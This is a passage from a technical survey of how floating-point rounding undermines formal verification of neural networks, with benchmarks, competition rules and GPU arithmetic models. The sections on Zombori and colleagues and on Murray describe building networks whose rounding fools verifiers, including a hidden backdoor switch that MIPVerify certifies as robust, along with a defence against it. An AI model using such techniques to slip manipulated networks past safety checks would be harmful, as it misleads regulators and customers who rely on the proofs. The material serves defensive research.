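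CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN extends, made none of these errors because its bounds are looser. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds no longer prevented errors when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers into one matrix when all the ReLUs between them are active. The merged matrix gives the same result in real arithmetic but rounds differently from the network, and this difference was enough to make all five routines produce a false proof.

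### A backdoor that the verifier missed

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that behaves the same when deployed as it does in real arithmetic, so the error is entirely the verifier's. One neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The exact sum is 1, and the network adds the numbers in an order that gives 1 in binary64. But a MILP solver rearranges its equations freely, and if it computes ω + 1 − ω, the 1 is lost and the result is 0. The solver then concludes that the neuron can never be active.

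Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of this network with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every version had a counterexample, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none. A disguised version without conspicuously large weights produced the same error in at least 92% of cases with the smallest ω, and in all cases with larger values.

They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in an ordinary digit classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel changes the predicted digit. This brightening is within the permitted radius of 0.1 for every image, so the correct error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

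Giving the verifier more precision than the network would not solve the problem, Zombori and colleagues point out, because an attacker could then rely on a rounding error that happens in the network but not in the verifier, as in the network with output x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴. Their defence randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but ω and −ω no longer cancelled. In about half of the trials, the switch stopped working, which removed the backdoor. In the rest, the switch still worked, but the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of the images. The defence targets only this trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect others to exist.

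Very small numbers cause rounding errors, as very large ones do. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) examines an older, unverified program that bounds how fast a network's output can change. For a network with two tiny weights, rounding led that program to a bound of 0, which would mean that the output never changes, but the predicted class flips at input 0. The paper's verified certifier calculates with exact fractions and gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the same network.

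### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for rounding in the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a neuron computes 1.3·x + 0.22, x is at most 1.1, and the machine keeps two significant digits. The exact maximum is 1.65. With ordinary rounding the verifier gets

1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 ≈ 1.4,   1.4 + 0.22 = 1.62 ≈ 1.6,

and would wrongly "prove" that the neuron never exceeds 1.6. Rounding up at each step gives 1.5 and then 1.8. This bound is looser than necessary but true.

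Outward rounding makes a verifier's bounds sound for the real-number network. The bounds also cover a deployed network that uses the same number format and performs the same operations in the same order, because an ordinarily rounded result lies between the result rounded down and the result rounded up.

Floating-point soundness is hard to guarantee mostly because of hardware and software limits. Processors have to switch rounding modes repeatedly, and PyTorch, which many GPU verifiers depend on, offers no control over the rounding mode. PyRAT therefore guarantees floating-point soundness on the CPU but not on the GPU, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

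### The order of a sum

If the deployed network adds in a different order from the verifier, outward rounding isn't enough. Take the earlier sum of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1, which is exactly 1. In binary32 the two groupings give these results:

| Grouping | Interval with outward rounding | Result with ordinary rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | [1, 1] | 1 |
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | [0, 2] | 0 |

A verifier that uses the grouping in the top row gets the interval [1, 1], which bounds the exact sum perfectly but misses the 0 that a device using the other grouping would output. Always using the grouping in the bottom row doesn't help in general, because the same problem occurs if the 1 and the −2²⁴ are swapped. Binary64 is worse here, since it gives [1, 1] for both groupings and so misses the 0 either way.

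In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can build a network that behaves differently in just one environment, and that every sound verifier they knew of, including those based on bound propagation, gives wrong results for such a network. Outward rounding had protected bound-propagation verifiers from attacks like the one on MIPVerify, but not from a difference between the real-number network and the deployed one.

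Usually nobody has written down the order the device will use. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, contains too little implementation detail, which is one reason to verify the network's program code instead. The order can even change between runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check the results of networks run on other people's hardware, lists three causes: parallel sums that finish in varying order, software that fuses several operations into one, and the scheduling of tasks on the chip. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows the network and takes considerable engineering work.

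Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They also suggest avoiding the problem through quantization. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and every implementation's error is below 0.005. Rounding each computed result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. Integer networks produce exact results directly.

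### JET, a constraint solver on the GPU

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot present JET, a solver that does outward rounding on the GPU. JET keeps an interval for each variable and shrinks these intervals by reasoning forwards and backwards through the network. If this doesn't settle the query, it cuts the widest input interval in half and tries again.

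The query N ≥ 1.1 on the running network shows what backward reasoning adds. Forward intervals only give y ≤ 2. Going backwards, JET could refute the query without splitting:

1. Since r2 is at most 1 and r1 + r2 is at least 1.1, r1 must be at least 0.1. The same goes for r2.
2. Both ReLUs are therefore active, so x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.1 and x2 exceeds x1 by at least 0.1. In intervals, this first gives x1 ≥ 0.1 and x2 ≤ 0.9, and then x2 ≥ 0.2 and x1 ≤ 0.8.
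3. With these ranges, t1 is at most 0.6 and t2 at most 0.8. To reach 1.1 in total, r1 must now be at least 0.3 and r2 at least 0.5.
4. This requires x2 ≥ 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and then x1 ≥ 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which contradicts x1 ≤ 0.8.

Outward rounding would change these numbers only in their last digits. When JET has to split, it tests the midpoint of each box as a possible counterexample and stops dividing a box once it is no wider than 10⁻⁶. If any such box remains and JET has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

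Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine instances of the SAT ReLU benchmark, which has known answers, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the attacks that other verifiers use to find counterexamples, to test only the solving. JET gave no wrong answers, but on both the processor and the GPU it solved only two small satisfiable instances and timed out on the other seven. PyRAT with sound rounding solved one. Tsao and Talbot blame the constant switching of rounding modes. NeuralSAT solved eight and Marabou six, with no wrong answers.

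More worryingly, α,β-CROWN answered unsat on two satisfiable instances, on both the processor and the GPU for one and on the processor for the other. The GPU version of PyRAT made the same error on both instances. These networks are unusually sensitive because one output has to be exactly 0, which only inputs made up of zeros and ones achieve, so a bound that is even slightly too high can exclude every solution. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic but don't trace them to particular operations, so the verifiers may instead be mishandling outputs that lie exactly on the boundary. With their competition settings, which include attacks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had answered the whole benchmark correctly in 2025.

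Tsao and Talbot also compare Gurobi with IBEX, an older interval solver, on a system of six trigonometric equations. Three of the six values in Gurobi's solution fall outside the box that IBEX guarantees to contain a true solution, which confirms that Gurobi's solutions aren't exact. But the differences are only about 10⁻¹⁴, and a ReLU network contains no sines or cosines, so the comparison provides little evidence of how often this matters for networks.

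JET deals with rounding in the verifier. It models the layers as functions over the real numbers, so its intervals don't cover every order in which a device might add numbers. It is currently practical only for very small networks.

### Exact and safe mixed-integer programming

A MILP verifier can avoid errors from its own rounding by solving the program exactly in rational arithmetic, or by keeping the fast floating-point solver and computing safe bounds from its results. Neumaier and Shcherbina described such bounds in 2004.

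The safe method tolerates slightly wrong multipliers, as the certificates for unsat answers do. In the certificate for the running network, the equation t1 + t2 = 0 has the multiplier 0.5, which gives y ≤ 1. If the solver returns 0.4999 instead, the bound has an extra term, 0.0001·(t1 + t2). Since t1 and t2 are each at most 1, this term is at most 0.0002, and the bound becomes y ≤ 1.0002. This is looser but still true, as long as the verifier rounds the last calculation upwards. If a checker uses exact fractions instead of rounding, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions, as Gokavarapu shows.

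When Jia and Rinard discussed exact MILP solvers in 2020, nobody had applied them to neural networks. Such solvers have since become easier to obtain. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) added to the solver SCIP an exact mode that solves MILPs without numerical tolerances. To save time, it replaces much of the exact arithmetic with floating-point calculations that round in a safe direction. A binary32 weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a user can enter a network's weights exactly.

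An exact solver alone doesn't make a verifier sound. Verifiers such as MIPVerify first compute a range for every neuron, and Jia and Rinard point out that this step has to be exact too. They also doubt that exact solving would be fast enough for all the arithmetic in a network.

The result would in any case apply only to the real-number network, which has no order of addition. To cover the deployed network, the verifier could replace each neuron's equation with

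t = w·x + b + e,   |e| ≤ E,

where E is the largest rounding error that the device can make in this neuron. Every run of the deployed network would then satisfy the conditions. Jia and Rinard consider this kind of conservative method more practical than exact solving. But E depends on how the device computes. Switching to Winograd convolution or to bfloat16 would require a new analysis, and larger values of E leave more queries undecided.

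### Lipschitz certificates for the deployed network

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, deals with rounding in both the verifier and the network. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast the lead of the predicted class can change as the input moves. If the lead at an image is m, it stays positive within distance ε whenever

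m > L·ε.

With a lead of 0.6, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the network is robust within ε of that image. Distance is Euclidean, not the largest change in any one pixel. The check takes milliseconds but is incomplete. L has to hold everywhere, so it is usually higher than the rate at which the lead can fall near a given image, and the check can fail even where the network is robust.

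Rounded networks have no useful Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be as close together as the number format allows, and rounding may still move their outputs apart by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and subtracts two error terms:

m̂ − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The deployed network computes a lead of m̂ at the image, which may differ from the exact lead by up to E₁. Moving to another image within distance ε lowers the exact lead by at most L·ε, and rounding at the new image can lower the computed lead by up to E₂. If E₁ is 0.02 and E₂ is 0.03, the example still passes, with 0.10 to spare.

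### An error bound for every order of addition

The error terms come from a standard result about rounded sums. When a neuron adds n products, the computed sum equals the exact sum for slightly different weights, in which no weight has changed by more than the fraction

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

In binary32, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻²⁴, so a neuron with 784 inputs behaves as if each weight were off by at most 0.005%. In a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻¹¹, the bound rises to 47%, which makes it nearly useless. Products too small for ordinary relative precision add a tiny further error.

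The bound holds for every order of addition. For the sum of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1, it allows an error of about three times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the three magnitudes, or roughly 6. It therefore allows results from about −5 to 7. This range includes both 0 and 1, but it shows how loose a bound can become when large terms cancel.

Murray carries the error from layer to layer with the rule

Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

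Dₖ is an upper limit on the total error after layer k, αₖ is how much the layer can magnify earlier errors, and βₖ is the rounding error the layer adds. With α = 2 and β = 0.00001 in each of three layers, the limit grows from 0.00001 to 0.00003 and then 0.00007. Before using the rule for a layer, the certifier checks that no number in that layer can overflow.

The worst-case rounding error is usually larger than the actual error. Before deployment, a developer can get a tighter limit that is still safe for a given image by running the network in both binary32 and binary64, measuring how far the values differ, and adding the small worst-case error of the binary64 run.

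Murray tested the method on networks for images and tabular data, including a test set of 500,000 examples. It rejected every certificate for which Murray had a counterexample, and on most networks it lost few of the correct ones. The main exception was a network for colour photographs, where the binary64 measurements recovered most of the lost certificates. ERAN, the only other public verifier of this kind that Murray knows of for networks of this size, lost most of its certificates on three of the five image networks, even in a version that underestimates its own rounding. Murray's certifier was also more than ten times faster.

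The guarantee covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions don't round, such as ReLU but not the sigmoid. The device must round to the nearest floating-point number, although Murray extends the theory on paper to devices that replace subnormal results with zero. A proof assistant has checked the main theory for sums computed from left to right, but the Python program that produced the results is separate and unverified. Murray developed both with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT.

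### How the competition treats borderline counterexamples

The annual competition has to decide what counts as a counterexample when the verifier and the network round differently. Earlier editions accepted small violations of any condition in the query, which can turn a query without solutions into one with solutions. For the query N > 1 on the running network, the input (1.00005, 0) gives an output above 1 but lies outside the permitted box. With an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a tool that returned this input would be judged right, even though another tool could correctly prove that no counterexample exists.

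The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs separately. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and compare the result with the query:

| Input | Output from ONNX Runtime | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the permitted region, by any amount | Any | Invalid |
| Permitted | Meets the output condition exactly | Correct, and counts against tools that answered unsat |
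| Permitted | Misses the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but doesn't count against tools that answered unsat |

The organisers separate the last case because a genuine counterexample near the boundary may evaluate slightly differently in ONNX Runtime than in the tool that found it. A side effect is that opposite answers can both get full points. For N > 1, the correct answer is unsat, but a tool could also get full points for answering sat by submitting (1, 0), where the output is exactly 1 and therefore within the tolerance.

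The rule also means that one floating-point run determines whether proofs about real numbers are scored as correct. For the network with output y = x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, every verifier that proves y ≥ 0.5 is right about the real-number network. But a binary32 run outputs 0, so any permitted input would count as a correct counterexample and the proofs would be penalised. The organisers acknowledge that a fixed reference makes results reproducible, but that the results of borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

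### Ordinary networks and manipulated ones

For conventionally trained networks run in binary32, rounding rarely seems to invalidate a proof. Murray looked for counterexamples to a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly but ignores rounding in the network. On three ordinary image networks, a search over all binary32 inputs found some, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a gradient-based attack on real test images found none. Such an attack can miss counterexamples, but most of the certificates had a margin much larger than the possible rounding error.

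The results of Zombori and colleagues also support this. Changing every weight in their ordinary digit classifier by up to one part in a million, much more than the rounding of a single binary32 operation, didn't alter MIPVerify's verdict on any test image. Jia and Rinard did find 82 counterexamples, but they first darkened each image until the proof was about to fail. Their random search always succeeded when the starting lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest lead it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the smallest leads around ordinary images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one image in a million would fall below the first figure and one in 3,000 below the second. The true distribution could be quite different.

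Some ordinary uses bring a verifier close to the boundary. For example, a binary search for the largest robust radius converges on queries with almost no slack, so the last few digits of its result deserve little trust. Rounding also matters more at lower precision. In a 16-bit format, Murray's counterexamples appeared at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in binary32.

An attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors arbitrarily large. Murray added large constants to one layer of each image network and cancelled them in the next. This changes almost nothing over the real numbers, and the certifier's verdicts hardly changed, but in binary32 the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images now had a counterexample at the usual radius. For the networks that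 classify clothing and colour photographs, 204 and 370 certified images had counterexamples, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These counts are minimums, since the search may have missed some counterexamples.

A company that verifies its own binary32 network can therefore reasonably treat rounding as a minor but unsolved problem. Proving a slightly larger radius than necessary gives some protection, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing. A regulator or customer who receives weights from someone else needs more than a proof about the real-number network, because neither that proof nor an accuracy test would reveal this kind of manipulation.

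## Checking the network's code with software verifiers, from 2021

Verifying the program that the device runs is one way to close the gap between the real-number network and the deployed one. Small networks on microcontrollers often run as plain C code, and software verifiers, which prove properties of programs, can model binary32 arithmetic exactly. One proof could then cover rounding, the order of additions and programming errors such as reading past the end of an array. So far, however, software verifiers have worked only on single layers and very small networks, and several have produced wrong results.

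### From C code to a formula

Sena and colleagues use ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs that passes its formulas to SMT solvers. The method has four steps:

1. Export the network as C code, with the weights as constants. Free tools such as keras2c and onnx2c do this for microcontrollers.
2. Write a short main function that gives the inputs arbitrary values, restricts them with "assume" statements and states the property as an assertion.
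3. Let the model checker unroll every loop, give each assignment a new variable and turn each "if" into a conditional term.
4. Add the negation of the assertion and pass the formula to a solver.

"Bounded" refers to the limit on how many times the checker unrolls a loop. In ordinary software this limit can leave longer runs unchecked, but the loops in a feed-forward network have fixed lengths, so the checker can unroll them completely. Unrolling makes the program much larger, though, since the two nested loops for a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs become 10,000 separate multiplications.

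ESBMC can state the formula in the SMT theory of floating-point numbers and have the solver do the bit-blasting. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, this worked better on embedded numerical programs than translating the arithmetic into bits beforehand.

### SoftSign

SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid because it needs no exponential:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

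Over the real numbers it never decreases. Manino and colleagues use it to show that the same formula in C does not have this property. A condensed version of their program is

```
float softsign(float x) { return x / (fabsf(x) + 1.0f); }

int main() {
  float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(isfinite(x1) && isfinite(x2));
  __VERIFIER_assume(x1 <= x2);
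  assert(softsign(x1) <= softsign(x2));
}
```

The first two lines of `main` allow any binary32 value, including NaN and infinity, which the third line then excludes. The core of the resulting query looks like this in SMT-LIB:

```
(assert (fp.leq x1 x2))
(define-fun d1 () Float32 (fp.add RNE (fp.abs x1) one))
(define-fun d2 () Float32 (fp.add RNE (fp.abs x2) one))
(define-fun s1 () Float32 (fp.div RNE x1 d1))
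(define-fun s2 () Float32 (fp.div RNE x2 d2))
(assert (not (fp.leq s1 s2)))
```

The query is sat. Manino and colleagues give the counterexample x1 = 15 and x2 ≈ 15.00000286, which is three ULPs higher. The two numbers between them behave oddly too:

| x | \|x\| + 1 after rounding | SoftSign in binary32 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
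| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at 16, so adding 1 can lose the last bit of x. The denominator rounds down in the second row, which makes the quotient too large, and rounds up in the last row, which makes the quotient too small.

A drop of 0.00000006 rarely matters by itself, but it can invalidate an argument that relies on the function never decreasing. For example, a verifier might bound SoftSign for inputs from 15 to 15.00000286 by evaluating only the two endpoints. With ordinary rounding, it would get 0.9375 and 0.93749994, and miss the output of 0.93750006 at an input between them.

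### Simplifying the program first

A model checker can shorten the formula before any solver sees it. One of Sena and colleagues' examples has two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and three ReLUs with the inputs

2x − 3y,   x + 4y,   3x + y.

The first ReLU's input lies between −3 and 2, the second's between 0 and 5, and the third's between 0 and 4. The last two inputs can never be negative, so the checker removes those ReLUs.

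Other simplifications change the function that the proof is about. For example, Sena and colleagues use a lookup table for the sigmoid, with 1,001 evenly spaced entries between −20 and 20, which keeps the error below 0.01. The table doesn't weaken the proof if the device uses it too. But if the device computes the sigmoid directly, the table's error is far larger than any rounding error, and the proof doesn't carry over without a separate argument.

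They also regroup long sums into balanced trees, as Giacobbe and colleagues did for quantized networks, and found this step crucial. In binary32, though, a proof about the regrouped formula does not strictly apply to the original code. Even with these aids, the two test networks were small, one with 4 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, and the other with 25 inputs, 14 hidden neurons and 5 outputs.

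Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, treat each combination of ReLU phases as one path through the program. They list the possible paths layer by layer, dropping a path as soon as its conditions contradict each other, and then check the property on each remaining path. For a network with 38 ReLUs, listing the paths took 15 hours and checking one property took under five and a half minutes. MathSAT took 43 minutes to check the same property on the whole network at once, and Z3 took more than five days. The list of paths can be reused, so the method would take less total time than MathSAT after about 24 properties of similar difficulty.

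### A benchmark with known answers

A test of a verifier's correctness needs queries whose answers are known. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, collected 607 such properties of C code and ran six leading software verifiers on them. All six gave many incorrect verdicts. The group has since expanded the collection to 912 instances, of which 450 are safe (the property holds) and 462 are unsafe. The answers in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 come from three sources:

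- **Exhaustive testing.** For functions and networks with one input, a computer can try every binary32 number in the range.
- **Construction.** Some networks have a known answer by design, such as the ones built from Boolean formulas.
- **Earlier verifiers.** The answers for 331 instances come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP.

The third source is the weakest, because the competition's verifiers work with real numbers. Manino and colleagues reran the competition's counterexamples on the C code and dropped the two of 208 unsafe instances for which no counterexample still worked. They had to trust the real-number verdicts for the 125 safe instances.

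Eight verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per instance. In the table, a false alarm is an "unsafe" verdict on a safe program, and a false proof is a "safe" verdict on an unsafe one.

| Verifier | Correct: safe | Correct: unsafe | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
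|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers were correct on 11% of the instances and incorrect on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. (Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, though they ran the competition version without changes.)

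CBMC outputs a full counterexample with each "unsafe" verdict, so a user can run the program on it and discard false alarms. Pinaka doesn't output counterexamples. Only PeSCo produced false proofs, which a user can't check this way. Nearly all the false alarms and false proofs came within the first few seconds, while the correct verdicts were spread over the whole 15 minutes.

### From single layers to whole networks

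The success rate falls quickly as the programs grow. The percentages in this table are averages over all eight verifiers:

| Category | Instances | Correct | Incorrect | Correct: CBMC | Correct: ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, 2 to 10 entries wide | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 | 25 |
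| Networks with a limited rate of change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| Networks built from Boolean formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Networks that correct errors in a bit pattern | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 | 0 |
| VNN-COMP: control networks | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| VNN-COMP: probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

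CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control-network queries and the other seven verifiers solved none, so the rate across all eight was 3%. These networks have at most 512 neurons, and real-number verifiers had answered the same queries in 2022.

Manino and colleagues examined ESBMC's limits more closely. Among the networks with a limited rate of change, it mostly solved those with four neurons per layer (69 to 77 parameters). With eight or more neurons per layer (at least 233 parameters), it found a few counterexamples but proved nothing, and most runs timed out. Among the networks built from Boolean formulas, ESBMC solved all 12 with five variables, four with eight variables and none of the larger ones. On those with more than about 6,000 parameters, it used very little memory, probably because it ran out of time before reaching the SMT solver.

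The polynomial networks have a single input, which the properties confine to an interval of width 0.1. If that interval lies between 1 and 2, it contains about 840,000 binary32 numbers, and a computer can run a small network on all of them within seconds. ESBMC, which encodes every bit of the arithmetic in a formula, timed out on 90 of these 96 instances. A solver would be most useful for networks with two or three inputs, where exhaustive testing is impractical, but such formulas are already too hard to solve for networks with one input.

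### Functions the verifier can't see into

Many activation functions call the C mathematical library, math.h, for an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent. A verifier can't determine what these calls return from the network's code alone, and the standards don't specify the exact results. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for the basic operations and the square root but only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of addition, multiplication and the library functions to each implementation. Two conforming machines can therefore return values of `expf(1.0f)` that differ in the last bits.

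CBMC handles most of these calls by letting them return any number, sometimes within a plausible range such as [−1, 1] for the cosine. Proofs remain valid because the true value is among those allowed, but false alarms are possible. If the property is that the hyperbolic tangent never decreases, the solver can report a false violation by assigning the function the value 0.5 at 1 and 0.1 at 2. Other verifiers reject such programs. 2LS, for example, returns "unknown" when a program calls a function on its list of mathematical functions.

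Manino and colleagues tried adding the source code of the functions to each program. They used MUSL, a general C library with small rounding errors, and CORE-MATH, which rounds every result correctly but often computes intermediate results in binary64. The table gives correct and incorrect verdicts on all 912 instances, 180 of which call these functions.

| Verifier | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
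|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Manino and colleagues call the overall improvement minor, but it was considerable for CBMC and Pinaka, since MUSL removed most of their false alarms with little change in the number of correct verdicts. ESBMC already has its own models of some functions, and the extra library code mainly gave it more to analyse. CPAChecker and PeSCo returned verdicts on more queries with MUSL, but most of the additional verdicts were wrong. UAutomizer rejected every program that included either library, even when the network never called it.

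CBMC raised 24 false alarms on networks built from Boolean formulas, and these networks use only ReLUs and sums, so library functions don't explain all the errors. When Manino and colleagues ran the networks on the supposed counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the property.

### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

SV-COMP keeps old versions of its entrants, so Manino and colleagues could run nine years of ESBMC on the new benchmark:

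| SV-COMP edition | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2019 | 170 | 89 | 34 |
| 2020 | 166 | 89 | 34 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC gave more correct verdicts in 2023 than in any other year, but it also gave 295 incorrect ones, and 210 of its 555 "safe" answers were false proofs. A faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops without unrolling them completely, caused the jump in 2022. Nobody noticed the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it in 2023, even though ESBMC had been competing on thousands of other C programs with known answers. A good record on general software is therefore weak evidence that a verifier handles floating-point code correctly.

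Other developers also corrected their tools once the first benchmark joined SV-COMP for the 2024 edition. In 2025 ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts but also ten false proofs. In 2026 it again made no errors, but it gave only 114 correct verdicts and timed out on everything else. The 2026 version is still preferable for users, although it solves only an eighth of the benchmark.

### What the proof assumes about the device

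If the verifier is right, its "safe" verdict applies to the C program as the verifier interprets it. The verdict holds on the device only if several other conditions are also met.

The verification result applies to the device only if the device runs this code. Microcontrollers often do, because the developer compiles the exported file. If the device runs the network through PyTorch or ONNX Runtime, the C file is a separate implementation of the same weights. The ONNX file doesn't define which implementation is right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the format has no formal semantics, and that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence without a formula.

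The compiler has to preserve the arithmetic, because the verifier checks the source code and doesn't account for operations that the compiler later fuses or reorders. The device also has to use the same math library as the proof. A proof that includes MUSL's exponential function doesn't apply to a device with a different one, unless the verifier allowed for every value that either could return.

One way around the library problem is to prove that two programs agree instead of proving a bound on the output. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a checker for GPU code written by language models. The checker treats the exponential as an unknown function and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so its proofs hold whatever the hardware's exponential returns. In one case, GPT-5-fast had replaced `expf` with `__expf`, which is faster but less accurate.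 The proof failed because the checker treats these as two different unknown functions, and the model went back to `expf`. This kind of proof can show that GPU code agrees with a reference program, but not that a network's output stays below 0.9.

### Why GPUs are harder to model

The first attempts to verify network code with ESBMC targeted GPUs. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (2019) applied it to networks written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the method, in which hand-written models replace NVIDIA's libraries and approximate their behavior. Sena and colleagues then limited their work to single-threaded C code.

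Replacing the libraries is not enough if the arithmetic is unknown. Recent GPUs multiply matrices in special units, called tensor cores by NVIDIA and matrix cores by AMD, that don't follow IEEE 754. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) explain in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that normalising and rounding after every addition would make the units more expensive, and that AI workloads tend to tolerate the resulting errors. An A100's tensor core, for example, adds eight products and a running total together, then rounds once.

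A small sum shows the effect:

1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴.

The exact result, 1 + 2⁻²³, can be represented exactly in binary32. A C loop that adds from left to right returns 1, because each addition ends in a tie that rounds down to 1. NVIDIA's V100 also returns 1, because its unit aligns all the terms first and cuts off everything below 2⁻²³. AMD's MI100 adds a small group of products exactly before it rounds (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026, *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*), so it returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The MI100 accepts subnormal numbers in its 16-bit format, but AMD's next generation doesn't. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software can't make small matrix products reproducible across devices.

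The manufacturers don't document these details. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, quote NVIDIA's manual: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." To work the details out, they wrote each plausible design as a formula, used the SMT solver cvc5 to find inputs on which two designs would give different results, and ran those inputs on the GPU to see which design matched. This corrected an earlier finding that tensor cores round towards zero. For 1 − 2⁻³⁰, rounding towards zero gives the next binary32 number below 1, whereas a unit that cuts off the low bits of the smaller term before subtracting gives 1.

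Knowing the chip is still not enough to predict the rounding, because the program's instructions can change before they run. NVIDIA's compiler produces code for a virtual machine, and if the compiled file contains no version for the GPU in use, the driver translates that code when the program starts. Valpey and colleagues give an example in which the same instruction runs on the tensor cores of older GPUs but becomes a series of ordinary multiply-adds on Ampere GPUs, with different rounding.

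The resulting models are good enough to use in a solver, but only testing supports them. Khattak and Mikaitis compared theirs with real GPUs on ten million random inputs per configuration and refined them until every result matched, but 16 products of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. A bit-exact proof about a network on such a GPU would therefore depend on a hardware model that nobody has proved correct, and the manufacturer is free to change the hardware's behavior in the next generation.
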